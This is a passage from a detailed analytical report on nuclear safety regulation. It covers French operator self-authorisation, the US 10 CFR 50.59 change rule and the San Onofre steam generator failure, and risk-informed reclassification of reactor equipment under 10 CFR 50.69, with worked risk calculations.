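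ASN again cited the operator's responsibility, the adequacy of the internal checks and the limitation to minor changes, and added that it still supervised EDF's activities under the system. A departure from the specifications could not involve physical changes to equipment important for protection, require a revision of the safety report or last more than two months. EDF also had to show either that it could not comply with the specifications or that complying would make the reactor less safe. Saving money was therefore not a sufficient reason, although a company can make compliance impossible by keeping too few spare parts.

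The departure also had to meet at least one of six criteria. Under one, EDF could deliberately create certain serious conditions, such as taking a safety system out of service, if staff would have more than an hour before they had to start moving the reactor to a safer state. Others allowed EDF to exceed the repair deadline for less important equipment, or to use an existing exception outside its usual conditions. EDF could also apply new operating documents early at a reactor if ASN had already agreed to them.

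Only one of the six criteria set a numerical limit on risk, requiring the added risk of a core melt to be below one in a million. EDF could not count any compensatory measures in this calculation. If it brought in a portable pump to replace a broken one, for instance, it had to calculate the risk as though the portable pump were absent. EDF could still count the reactor's permanent safety systems, so the classification excluded credit for only some safeguards.

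The decision does not specify whether the limit applies to the total risk over the life of the change. If it does, the permitted duration matters. A fault that raises the risk by 9 in a million a year adds 0.75 in a million over one month, which is within the limit, but 1.5 in a million over two months, which exceeds it. The other criteria set no numerical limit on risk, so a departure that qualified because of a late repair could last twice as long and add twice the risk without breaching one.

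EDF had to tell ASN about each authorisation before using it, but the decision set no minimum notice. ASN's inspectors could question the people involved and see their documents. Every three years EDF also had to identify temporary changes that kept recurring and consider writing them into the permanent specifications. This made it harder for a temporary change to become routine without anyone examining it as a permanent one.

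### What changed after consultation

ASN consulted the public on both decisions. The consultation on the core and fuel decision ran for three weeks in August and September 2013, and ASN did not explain in the final text what it had changed as a result.

The largest difference between the June draft and the July decision on temporary departures (ASN, 2014) is the time limit, which doubled from one month to two. The public consultation ran from 25 June to 10 July. EDF revised its own procedure on 10 July and sent ASN comments the next day. Neither the draft nor the decision gives a reason for the longer limit, so it is unclear whether EDF or a member of the public asked for it.

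The record-keeping rules also changed. EDF had to keep the opinions of consulted experts, where the draft had mentioned only the requests sent to them, but ASN dropped a requirement for signatures on attendance lists for panel meetings.

### Evidence on how it worked

When EDF first used internal authorisation, to dismantle the Chooz A reactor, ASN suspended the work. In September 2005 EDF reported on its first 18 months of using the system, including the lessons of the suspension. ASN concluded in *The Situation of Nuclear Installations Being Decommissioned in 2005* that EDF's organisation now worked satisfactorily. The suspension shows that ASN was still monitoring the work and was prepared to intervene. ASN's later conclusion is weaker evidence about working reactors than about dismantling, because the hazards and the cost of delay are much greater at working reactors.

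A wider review of EDF's safety management in 2008 gives more reason for caution. ASN thought that EDF's practices should allow it to keep improving safety in a competitive market. But incident reports sometimes showed that decisions had been made without the safety engineer, or that someone responsible for an independent check lacked independence. During shutdowns, when mid-loop operation and restarts take place, operating staff did not always have time to prepare a response to demands from the managers running the shutdown.

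ASN also criticised EDF's system for reviewing how its managers weighed safety against demands such as electricity production. The system checked whether managers had consulted the right people and decided at the right level, but not whether the decision was sound, and power stations used it little or inconsistently. A regulator that relies on internal authorisation files could make the same mistake, since a file can contain every required opinion and still support a bad decision. American aviation authorities face a similar problem when they delegate certification work to employees of aircraft makers.

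### From internal authorisation to notification

A law of August 2015 changed how France classifies modifications to nuclear sites. *Substantial* modifications, such as an increase in a site's maximum capacity, go through a procedure similar to the one for a new site. *Notable* modifications rank below these and need either ASN's authorisation or only a notification to ASN, depending on their importance.

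According to ASN, the internal authorisation systems it had already approved served until the end of 2017 as the list of modifications that needed only notification under the new law. This meant that some changes were exempt from ASN's authorisation under criteria that operators had helped to write for their own use. ASN ended this arrangement with Decision 2017-DC-0616, adopted on 30 November 2017, which set rules for notable modifications at all major sites.

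Under notification, the operator still makes the first decision about which procedure a modification needs. Notification may change little in practice for temporary departures from operating specifications, because EDF already had to inform ASN before each one. For fuel changes, a notification for each modification replaces a system based on an annual list.

EDF has kept a separate internal safety organisation. In its report on 2024, ASN described safety engineers and auditors at each power station who check the reactors' safety every day, a national team that checks their work, and a general inspector who reports to EDF's chairman.

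ASN merged with its technical support institute in January 2025 to form the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR). The regulator has kept some decisions for itself. During the start-up of EDF's new Flamanville 3 reactor, ASN required its own authorisation before the reactor first exceeded 25 percent of full power, because different systems protect the core above that level. It set another hold point at 80 percent.

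## The San Onofre steam generators

American reactor operators also decide for themselves whether a modification needs the regulator's approval. EDF worked from a list of permitted operations, whereas American operators answer a fixed set of questions in 10 CFR 50.59, a federal regulation that dates from 1962. In 2009, Southern California Edison answered them for the new steam generators at its San Onofre power station and concluded that the design did not need approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Tubes inside the generators then wore far faster than expected. Both reactors had shut down by the end of January 2012, and neither ran again.

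### How the rule works

A reactor's *final safety analysis report* describes the plant, the accidents it must withstand and the calculations that show it can. The licence also includes technical specifications, which set operating limits. To change the specifications, an operator must always apply for a licence amendment, the American form of prior approval.

For other changes, the operator starts with *screening*, which asks whether the change could make equipment, procedures or calculations in the safety report do their job less well. A replacement pump that delivers less water than the old one would need further analysis, for example. The operator then writes an *evaluation* against eight criteria. It needs an amendment if the change would:

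1. cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report covers;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. make a new type of accident possible;
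6. make possible a malfunction with a different result from any in the safety report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding;
8. depart from a calculation method that the safety report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The rule does not define "minimal" or attach a number to it. Suppose a valve fails once in 1,000 attempts and its replacement would fail 1.1 times in 1,000. Engineers might disagree about whether that increase is minimal. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, tests and experiments"* (2016), the industry guidance that the NRC endorses does not clearly define the term either. One inspector with over ten years' experience had gone back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what it meant.

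Under the definition of the last criterion, an operator may adjust part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious. It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application".

These criteria compare a change with the existing safety report, which already takes credit for the plant's safety systems. They are therefore closer to the French conditions for internal authorisation than to the British rule on unmitigated consequence. (A separate American rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets operators sort equipment into safety categories.)

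Operators send very few changes to the NRC for approval. NRC staff estimated in 2015 that operators carry out about 475 screenings and five evaluations per reactor each year. The eight criteria alone lead to about one amendment application per site every ten years. At a site with two reactors, that is about one application for every 9,500 screenings.

An operator has good reason to avoid a license amendment. The NRC announces each application, and members of the public can request a hearing. In *Stakeholder Input on "Review of Lessons Learned"*, a letter on behalf of the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, Ginsberg (2014) writes that even uncontested proceedings often last a year or more.

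An operator that makes a change without an amendment must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need one. It must keep records of changes to the plant for as long as the licence lasts. At least every two years, it also sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. Industry guidance recommends keeping records of the screening, which settles about 99 percent of cases, but NRC staff say the rule does not require them.

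NRC inspectors check a sample every three years. In 2009, their instructions called for 6 to 12 evaluations and 12 to 25 changes that the operator had screened out. At average rates, a site with two reactors would have produced about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings over three years. Inspectors would have checked up to 40 percent of the evaluations but less than 1 percent of the screenings.

### New generators for two old reactors

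San Onofre's two remaining reactors, Units 2 and 3, began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984 on the coast north of San Diego. Each had two steam generators about 20 metres tall, in which hot radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes. By the early 2000s the generators were deteriorating, and Edison expected them to wear out well before the licences expired in 2022. Edison planned to replace all four for about $680 million and hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build the new ones.

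The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the originals, but each held 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and weighed 23.6 tons more, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014). They also had a larger surface area for heat transfer, a new tube alloy and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating.

Edison wanted to avoid an amendment from the start. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, pointed out that a design specification required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying replacement without NRC approval. The NRC saw nothing wrong with this. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation Event*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) replied for the NRC's staff that the guidance lets an operator redesign a change so that it no longer needs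 approval. They argued that a change within the criteria still protects the public adequately, which is reasonable only if the operator applies the criteria correctly.

The new generators did require Edison to get amendments to the technical specifications on tube inspection and repair and on the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. The NRC approved the amendments in June 2009 but did not review the generators' design in detail.

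Edison's screening found only three matters that needed an evaluation, all of them changes in calculation methods. For instance, its engineers had calculated some stresses with the computer program ABAQUS instead of ANSYS. Edison therefore marked the seven criteria on accidents, malfunctions and barriers "N/A" and answered "no" to the one on methods. As a result, it did not test any of the physical differences between the old and new generators against the criteria.

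Three NRC inspectors reviewed this file in August and September 2009 as one of 35 items. The inspector responsible for it was doing roughly their second inspection of this kind and recalled spending two or three days on it. A colleague was still in training. They reported no problems. Edison began installing the generators in Unit 2 that September and finished Unit 3 in February 2011.

### The leak and the closure

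On 31 January 2012, a tube in Unit 3 leaked and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that a member of the public might have received 0.0000005 mSv, or one two-millionth of the annual limit. The plant's safety systems worked as intended.

The damage inside the generators was more serious than the leak. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had significant wear from rubbing against each other. Eight failed pressure tests, so they could have failed in some accidents. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and inspections there eventually found two tubes with the same kind of wear. Six of its tubes needed plugging, and Edison plugged another 186 as a precaution. The damage appeared after the equivalent of about one year at full power in Unit 3 and 1.7 years in Unit 2, according to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*.

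The cause was *fluid-elastic instability*. A fast flow of steam and water makes a tube vibrate slightly, and above a critical speed the vibration draws energy from the flow and keeps growing. The San Onofre tubes had a U-shaped bend at the top of the generator, and the support bars did not press on them firmly enough to stop them moving in the plane of the bend. Mitsubishi's computer model also miscalculated the flow, so the real safety margin was much smaller than predicted.

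The tubes are one of the barriers that keep radioactive water inside the plant. A leak from one tube is a small problem, but this flaw weakened many tubes at once, and all four generators had essentially the same design. A single accident could have broken several worn tubes together, which is called a common-cause failure.

Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days before inspecting its tubes again. In May 2013, an NRC licensing board ruled that the agency's process for deciding whether to allow a restart amounted to a licence amendment, which would have given the public a right to request a hearing. Edison announced on 7 June that it would close both reactors permanently, and it gave no reason in its formal letter to the NRC. The NRC's commissioners later set the board's ruling aside because the closure had made it irrelevant.

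### Whether Edison needed an amendment

A special NRC inspection team investigated the leak in 2012 and recorded only a minor violation of 10 CFR 50.59, which was that Edison had not shown that the NRC had approved ABAQUS for this purpose. The team decided that using ABAQUS would not have required a license amendment, because the NRC had accepted the program for "similar" uses at other plants, although the rule refers to the "intended" use. The NRC later found a more serious violation of a separate rule on design control, because Edison had not verified the calculations of flow and vibration. It rated that violation as having low to moderate safety significance for Unit 3.

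The Inspector General, the NRC's internal watchdog, was more critical in 2014. Its investigators found at least 14 changes in calculation methods that Edison's screening had not listed. Two NRC specialists who read the file at its request found unsupported general claims, such as that the new materials were a "vast improvement". The Inspector General concluded that there was no assurance that NRC inspectors had been right in 2009 to agree that Edison needed no amendment.

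Senior NRC officials gave the investigators conflicting answers. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that the design had increased the likelihood of a malfunction more than minimally, so Edison should have applied for an amendment. The official said Edison knew that some calculations of flow speed looked wrong but judged them acceptable. The leader of the special inspection thought that Edison had not needed an amendment, but admitted that the team could have missed something. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office could not tell whether Edison had needed one.

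Another inspector made the legal argument for Edison that a new flow model could not depart from the method in the safety report, because the report did not describe how engineers had modelled the flow in the original generators. By this logic, an operator with a less detailed safety report would need approval for fewer changes.

Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC in June 2012 to make Edison apply for an amendment. Dean, who had also signed the lessons-learned report, gave the NRC's final answer in October 2015 in *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*. He ruled that the request was moot because the plant had closed, and added that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment had been consistent with the rule. But he also wrote that no further work was warranted to establish conclusively whether the Inspector General had found more violations, which left the doubts about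 the 14 unlisted changes unresolved.

Six months later, the NRC told operators in a notice that Edison should have evaluated all 14 against the criteria (NRC 2016). The NRC had not taken enforcement action over them because the issue arose after Edison had decided to close the plant. Still, it might be that none of the 14 would have required an amendment. A separate NRC investigation did not substantiate an allegation that an Edison employee had deliberately given inspectors incomplete information.

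### Whether a full review would have found the flaw

The head of the regional office at the time of the replacement told the Inspector General that the NRC would not have approved the generators as designed. Reviewers would have asked why the design allowed the flow around the tubes to be 95 percent steam by volume, when no other plant exceeded 90 percent.

Others disagreed. A later deputy head of the office thought reviewers would probably have accepted the results of Mitsubishi's model without finding its error. The acting head of the reactor office also doubted that a review would have caught the problem.

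During the special inspection, an NRC researcher ran an independent model of the flow and found inconsistencies with Edison's. This supports the more optimistic view, because it shows that the NRC had the skills to find the problem. However, the researcher already knew that the tubes had worn, and reviewers in 2009 might not have run their own model. A full review would have improved the chances of finding the flaw, mainly because the steam figure was so unusual, but might still have missed it.

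Ginsberg argued that the rule had worked well and that San Onofre was mainly a failure of design control. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under 10 CFR 50.59, and six had done so after an amendment. A former head of the NRC's reactor office said the agency had not had a problem with those 53. That suggests most of the designs were sound, but it is weaker evidence that operators classified the replacements correctly, because a good steam generator works even if the operator answered the questions badly.

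Ginsberg also pointed out that the NRC can read an operator's evaluation and insist on approving the change first. At San Onofre, inspectors had a version of the evaluation before installation began and did not object. One senior NRC official said of Edison, "They screwed it up and we didn't pick it up." Friends of the Earth complained that the NRC had learned of the design problem only after the leak released radiation, and Dean conceded this was factually correct.

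### Wrong answers and missing questions

In classifying the steam generator replacement, Edison left out changes and made claims without evidence when answering the rule's questions. Better training, more inspection time and a second reader could reduce such mistakes. The NRC allowed about 350 hours for inspecting a steam generator replacement, but only about 60 were for the design, including the 10 CFR 50.59 review.

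Better answers would probably not have prevented the leak, though, because the rule does not cover whether a design works. It depends on the operator having verified that beforehand. Dapas and colleagues concluded that Edison's evaluation had no bearing on the design error that caused the leak. The rule also does not cover whether a design goes beyond the industry's experience, and its threshold for approval does not depend on a project's size or complexity.

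This gap is serious because an operator uses its own calculations to judge whether a malfunction has become more likely. Mitsubishi's model wrongly predicted that the tubes would be stable, which gave Edison less reason to think the design needed NRC approval. The same error therefore weakened the design and made outside review of it less likely, much as one fault can disable several parts of a machine in a common-cause failure.

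The British rule on unmitigated consequence does not depend on the design calculations in this way. If the generators were badly designed and no safeguards worked, many broken tubes could let radioactive water escape from the containment building, so the replacement would probably have gone into the top category whatever the model predicted. ONR would then have had to approve the work, although its reviewers might also have missed the flaw.

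The regional head who called the generators unapprovable suggested requiring a license amendment for any major component of the reactor's cooling system. NRC staff decided in 2015 that the rule was adequate as written, but they considered updating inspection procedures to flag major modifications that experts might need to examine before the reactor runs.

### What the NRC has changed, and what it proposes

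Most of the NRC's response dealt with the quality of the answers. The 2016 notice explained Edison's mistakes to other operators, and inspectors got an online refresher course. Staff also planned to stop endorsing a misleading sentence in the industry guidance. An operator could have read it as permission to compare a new method's results with those of any approved method, even one not in the operator's own safety report.

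The 2016 audit found that problems remained. Inspectors with over ten years' experience said they had received no formal training on the rule since qualifying. Some found the guidance convoluted. The NRC branch responsible for the process considered the guidance the best available and did not know about most of the inspectors' concerns.

The NRC also stopped reviewing operators' summaries of changes made without its approval. In 2014, the Inspector General had found that NRC managers reviewed only 5 of 21 recent updates to safety reports within the required 90 days, and that only two of the reviews mentioned these summaries. Staff promised better guidance for the reviews, but the NRC then decided to rely on inspections from October 2016, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. Operators must still submit the summaries.

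Larger changes may follow from an executive order of May 2025, which required the NRC to revise all its regulations. On 1 July 2026 the NRC announced a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would amend 10 CFR 50.59 in two ways. The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

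One amendment would let operators use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. That could make the judgement less subjective. But an estimate for San Onofre could have relied on the same faulty model of the flow, and its precision might have made the wrong answer more convincing.

The other amendment would let operators change calculation methods without the NRC review now required, if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking their models and measuring the uncertainty in the results. Such a programme might have exposed the error in Mitsubishi's model at San Onofre if it had covered the supplier's software. But the operator would be responsible for the programme, and the NRC would review fewer methods.

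For reactors licensed under a newer, risk-based approach, NRC (2026) already accepts an industry procedure for evaluating changes as an alternative to the eight criteria.

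## Downgrading safety equipment in American reactors

An American rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets a reactor operator reclassify equipment already installed in its plant. If the operator finds that a pump, valve or cable matters little to safety, it can drop much of the extra testing and paperwork that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) otherwise requires. The NRC approves the operator's method once, through a licence amendment. The operator then applies it to one system after another without asking the NRC to approve each result.

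The rule mainly concerns *safety-related* equipment, which a plant needs to withstand a fixed list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. This equipment gets *special treatment*, meaning requirements beyond normal industrial practice. For example, the operator may need proof that a motor works in hot steam and that its manufacturer followed a nuclear quality-assurance programme. A similar industrial motor comes without those tests and records.

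In the early years of nuclear power, regulators had little operating experience to draw on when they chose the list of accidents. By 2005, American reactors had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years. Each plant also had a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that calculates how often combinations of failures would cause a serious accident. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), these models showed that some equipment classified as safety-related has little effect on safety, while some equipment without that classification has a large effect.

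### Four categories

The rule keeps the old division between safety-related and other equipment, then divides each group by importance. This produces the four "risk-informed safety classes", or RISC categories, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*.

| Category | Safety-related? | Importance to safety | Treatment |
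|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Yes | Significant | Special treatment continues |
| RISC-2 | No | Significant | The operator must ensure that it performs as well as the classification assumes |
| RISC-3 | Yes | Low | General duties replace most special treatment |
| RISC-4 | No | Low | The rule adds no treatment requirements |

An operator that uses the rule must therefore look for both equipment that deserves more attention (RISC-2) and equipment that deserves less (RISC-3).

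Equipment in RISC-3 no longer has to meet the NRC's quality-assurance rules or its requirements for testing electrical equipment in accident conditions. Operators no longer have to report its failures under the usual event-reporting rules. They must still inspect and test it, correct faults, and have "reasonable confidence" that it would work in an accident or an earthquake, and they cannot remove it from the plant. The NRC acknowledged in Regulatory Guide 1.201, issued for trial use in 2006, that these general duties give less assurance than special treatment does.

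Operators choose which systems to reclassify, and the Nuclear Energy Institute expects them to base that choice on the benefit. They must classify a whole system at a time, so they cannot classify only its most expensive valves. When an operator first relaxes the treatment of a system, it does not need to evaluate the change under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that Edison applied to its steam generators.

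### Ranking a valve

The ranking starts from the *core damage frequency*, the model's estimate of how often a reactor's fuel will overheat and suffer serious damage. Suppose this is 10 times in a million years for one reactor. The operator then calculates two measures of each component's importance.

*Fussell-Vesely importance* (FV) is the share of the core damage frequency that would disappear if the component never failed:

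FV = (F − F₀) / F

Here F is the present core damage frequency and F₀ is the frequency with a perfect component. *Risk achievement worth* (RAW) is the number of times more frequent core damage would be if the component never worked:

RAW = F₁ / F

Here F₁ is the frequency with the component permanently failed. A very reliable component can have a low FV and a high RAW, because it seldom fails but its failure would greatly increase the frequency.

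Under the institute's guideline, a component is provisionally safety-significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is above 0.005 or its risk achievement worth (RAW) is above 2. For a common-cause failure, the RAW threshold is 20. The guideline's example is valve A, which does the same job as valves B and C.

| Failure | FV | RAW |
|---|---|---|
| A fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 |
| A fails to stay closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 |
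| A is closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 |
| A, B and C fail to open from a shared cause | 0.004 | 54 |
| A and B fail to open from a shared cause | 0.0007 | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open from a shared cause | 0.0006 | 4.9 |

The FV values add up to 0.01082, more than twice the threshold. For RAW, the operator uses the highest value instead of the sum. If valve A alone never opened, core damage would become 1.7 times as frequent, rising from 10 to 17 times in a million years. That is below the threshold of 2 because valves B and C could still open. But if a shared cause disabled all three, core damage would happen 540 times in a million years. Valve A is therefore safety-significant because of both its FV total and the shared-cause failure, which applies equally to B and C.

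The operator repeats the ranking with higher and lower rates of human error and common-cause failure, in case a doubtful assumption has hidden a component's importance. It also assesses fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdowns separately. If a plant has no full risk assessment for one of these, the operator can use a simpler analysis, but then everything the analysis relies on stays in the significant class. This gives operators a reason to build better models, which usually let them downgrade more equipment.

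A component that matters in only one kind of accident can still be classified as having low safety significance. Suppose its FV is 0.02 for fires and zero for all other accidents, and fires account for a tenth of the core damage frequency. Its weighted average is 0.002, which is below the threshold, so the operator's experts may decide it has low significance.

### Checks on a low ranking

A safety-related component that ranks low must then pass a defence-in-depth check. For each accident in which the plant needs the component, the operator assumes that it has failed, along with any identical low-ranked components in the same system, and counts the equipment that could still prevent core damage. In the table, a *train* is a set of equipment that can do the job by itself, and a redundant system has more than one train.

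| How often the event is expected | Example | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Reactor trip | Three different trains, or two redundant systems |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of outside power | One train and one redundant system |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Broken steam generator tube | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large break in a cooling pipe | One redundant automatic system |

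The check also covers the containment building. For example, a valve that can isolate a steam generator after a tube breaks would stay in the significant class, because the leak could carry radioactive material out of the building.

The operator then runs a *sensitivity study*, increasing the failure rates of all the low-ranked components at once and recalculating the risk. The guideline suggests multiplying the rates by 3 to 5. This matters because small risks can add up. Ten components with an FV of 0.005 each account for 5 percent of the core damage frequency. If they all failed three times as often, the example reactor would suffer at least one more case of core damage in a million years (10 × 0.05 × 2), even though none of the ten exceeded the threshold.

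Finally, a panel of experts reviews the results. Together, its members must cover plant operation, design, safety analysis, systems engineering and risk assessment, and the guideline recommends at least five people. A simple majority can decide. Most or all members work for the operator, as on the French panels, but their power is more limited. They can move a component up to the significant class, but they cannot move it down if the main risk ranking or the defence-in-depth check put it there. But they can send a component back for a new evaluation if they think the first one was wrong, which gives a panel a way to seek a lower class.

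### How much extra risk the NRC allows

The operator compares the result of the sensitivity study with limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). The limits apply to the increase in core damage frequency for one reactor.

| Increase per million years | NRC's position |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Will consider it, usually without requiring a figure for the reactor's total |
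| 1 to 10 | Will consider it only if the total is below 100 |
| More than 10 | Will not normally consider it |

The limits are ten times stricter for accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material before people nearby can take shelter or leave. The NRC treats the limits as approximate when it reviews a proposal, but an operator that approves its own changes must ask the NRC to review any change that exceeds them.

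Besides staying within the limits, a change must comply with existing regulations, preserve defence in depth and keep adequate safety margins, and the operator must monitor its effects. The NRC thought a more permissive approach was possible in theory, but chose to allow only small increases in risk because of uncertainty and because new safety problems continue to emerge.

It treats defence in depth separately because a risk assessment includes only the failures that analysts have thought of. Several layers of protection may still help against a failure nobody foresaw, such as the tube wear at San Onofre.

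Regulatory Guide 1.174 lists seven considerations for judging the effect of a change on defence in depth:

1. Is there still a reasonable balance between preventing accidents, preventing core damage, containing radioactive material and protecting the public?
2. Does the plant avoid relying too much on procedures and inspections to make up for weaker equipment?
3. Do its systems have enough redundancy, independence and diversity for the accidents they may face?
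4. Are there adequate defences against common-cause failures?
5. Do several barriers still hold in the radioactive material?
6. Are there sufficient defences against human error?
7. Does the plant still meet the intent of its design criteria?

For the fourth consideration, the operator must supplement the risk assessment by judging whether the change could introduce a new shared cause of failure, make an existing one more likely, or weaken a defence against it.

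The draft guide called these seven items "factors". The Nuclear Energy Institute said this might be too prescriptive and suggested "considerations", and the NRC agreed. None of the seven has a numerical pass mark. A change passes if it has no "significant" effect on them, and the operator is the first to judge what is significant. The test is broader than the risk limits, but its results are easier to dispute.

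### What three layers are worth

The usual argument for downgrading a pump is that other equipment could do its job. Suppose a reactor has three layers of protection, each of which fails once in 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. That risk is low enough that the plant could take less care of any one layer.

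Now suppose that 10 percent of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three, such as a faulty batch of seals. The chance of such a failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. The remaining failures are independent, and the chance that all three coincide is 0.009³, or less than one in a million. The total chance of losing all three layers is therefore almost exactly one in 1,000, about a thousand times higher than in the first calculation.

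Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth layer with the same seals would barely reduce it. Halving the number of shared failures would roughly halve the risk.

The institute's valve example has the same pattern. For a single failure with probability *p*, the two importance measures are related by RAW − 1 = FV × (1 − *p*) / *p*. The figures for valve A therefore imply that it fails to open about once in 350 attempts. Three valves failing independently at that rate would all fail together about once in 43 million attempts. The figures for the shared cause imply that it disables all three about once in 13,000 attempts, which is more than 3,000 times as often. The numbers are illustrative, but they come from the industry's own guideline.

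Other layers are therefore a good reason to downgrade a component only if the layers are likely to fail for different reasons. Special treatment helps ensure this. Quality assurance can catch a bad batch before fitters install it, and tests in hot steam can expose a seal that would fail everywhere in the building at once. Relaxing these requirements could increase the 10 percent in the example as well as the overall failure rate.

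### When each layer depends on the others

Another objection is that the argument is circular. Suppose systems A, B and C can each cool the reactor. The operator downgrades A because B and C are available, then B because A and C are available, and finally C because A and B are available. Each decision looks reasonable on its own, but by the end none of the systems gets the special treatment that made it a dependable backup for the others.

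If relaxed treatment made each system fail three times as often, the chance of three independent failures would rise by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), for example from one in a million to 27 in a million. If each failed five times as often, the chance would rise by a factor of 125. An operator that studied one system at a time would find only a threefold or fivefold increase.

The sensitivity study addresses this problem by raising the failure rates of all the downgraded components together. Operators must include systems they classified earlier and check whether a later downgrade has undermined the reasons for an earlier one. If the combined increase in risk is too large, the guideline suggests a lower FV threshold, such as 0.0025, which would move some components back to the significant class.

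However, the guideline requires only that the multiplier not produce a risk above the NRC's limits and that the operator's monitoring be able to detect a failure-rate increase of the chosen size. The first condition has a weakness, because it could allow an operator to pick a multiplier low enough to pass. The second limits this, because a lower multiplier requires the operator to detect a smaller increase.

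The study also leaves out shared causes that affect several systems. Risk assessments usually include common-cause failures within a system, such as the three valves failing together, but seldom include those across systems. The institute argued that such failures contribute little to risk because systems differ in design and working conditions. The NRC told operators not to rely on this discussion when deciding how to treat equipment. In Regulatory Guide 1.201, it said that the sensitivity study cannot address an increase in these failures after treatment changes.

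The defence-in-depth check has a similar gap. It assumes that identical low-ranked components in the same system all fail, so three identical valves cannot serve as one another's backup. But it lets an operator count other systems as backup even if they contain downgraded equipment, so systems A, B and C could all pass by relying on each other. This is reasonable if the systems really are different. However, the institute's guideline notes that operators may buy equipment with less special treatment and use it in several systems, where a single manufacturing fault could affect all of them.

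The NRC relies on testing, monitoring and repairs to find these faults. Operators must review their classifications at least once every two refuelling shutdowns, or about every three years at a plant that refuels every 18 months. Under the guideline, they investigate if a group of similar components fails more than twice as often as expected. This threshold is meant to catch a problem before failures reach the three- to fivefold increase used in the sensitivity study.

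Detecting a rise in the failure rate is difficult with reliable equipment, because failures are rare. Suppose a plant has 50 valves of one type, tests each one four times a year and expects one failure in 1,000 tests. It would expect 0.6 failures in three years, so two failures would trigger an investigation. If the valves became three times as likely to fail, there would still be a 46 percent chance of no more than one failure in that time. If nothing had changed, there would be a 12 percent chance of a false alarm. The NRC warned in 2006 that waiting for failures to double might not be practical for equipment that seldom fails.

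Routine tests may also miss faults that appear only in an accident, such as seals that fail in steam. The NRC argued that a shared fault could escape detection only if it developed quickly or stayed hidden. This is reassuring about gradual wear but less so about seals like these. The NRC also offered operators the alternative of keeping the parts of special treatment that prevent known kinds of shared failure. This answers the objection better than monitoring does, but it works only if engineers already know what could go wrong.

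The circularity objection is therefore strongest for hidden faults that affect several systems. The checks resolve most of it for ordinary wear and for identical parts within a system.

### From South Texas to Vogtle

The NRC first allowed this kind of downgrading in 2001, when it exempted the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, from many special-treatment requirements. It issued a general rule in November 2004. Operators were slow to use the rule, even though the industry had helped to write the guidance. Southern Nuclear submitted the pilot application, for its Vogtle plant in Georgia, on 31 August 2012, almost eight years after the rule. The NRC planned to revise the guidance based on its review of the application.

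At about the same time, the NRC decided to concentrate its inspections on whether operators had classified equipment properly and on how they treated equipment in the two significant categories. This uses inspectors' time sensibly if the classifications are right, but a pump wrongly put in RISC-3 gets less attention from both the operator and the NRC. Inspecting the classifications is therefore the more valuable half of the plan.

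Under the November 2021 version of the NRC's inspection procedure (NRC, 2021), inspectors verify that the operator has considered its data on downgraded (RISC-3) equipment and adjusted the classification or treatment where necessary. Since operators no longer have to send the usual event reports on this equipment, the best evidence of whether it fails more often is in their own test and repair records. Without figures from those records, it is hard to judge the downgrades from a plant's good safety record, because the equipment may be needed only in a rare accident.

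Some proposed methods would also give more weight to how likely equipment is to fail. NRC staff have reviewed a method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, for classifying pipes and other passive equipment. Under methods the NRC had already approved, a pipe was safety-significant if its rupture would carry more than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage, however unlikely the rupture was. The new method also considers how often the pipe would rupture. The NRC pointed out that a pipe could therefore get a low classification even if its rupture were certain to cause core damage, provided the estimated frequency of rupture was as low as once in 100 million years.

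The older methods are closer to the British rule on unmitigated consequence, although they still count the plant's other safety systems. They also depend less on the estimated frequency of ruptures, which nobody can check. By 2005, reactors worldwide had operated for a combined total of a little over 10,000 years, far too few to distinguish one rupture every 100 million years from one every million years.

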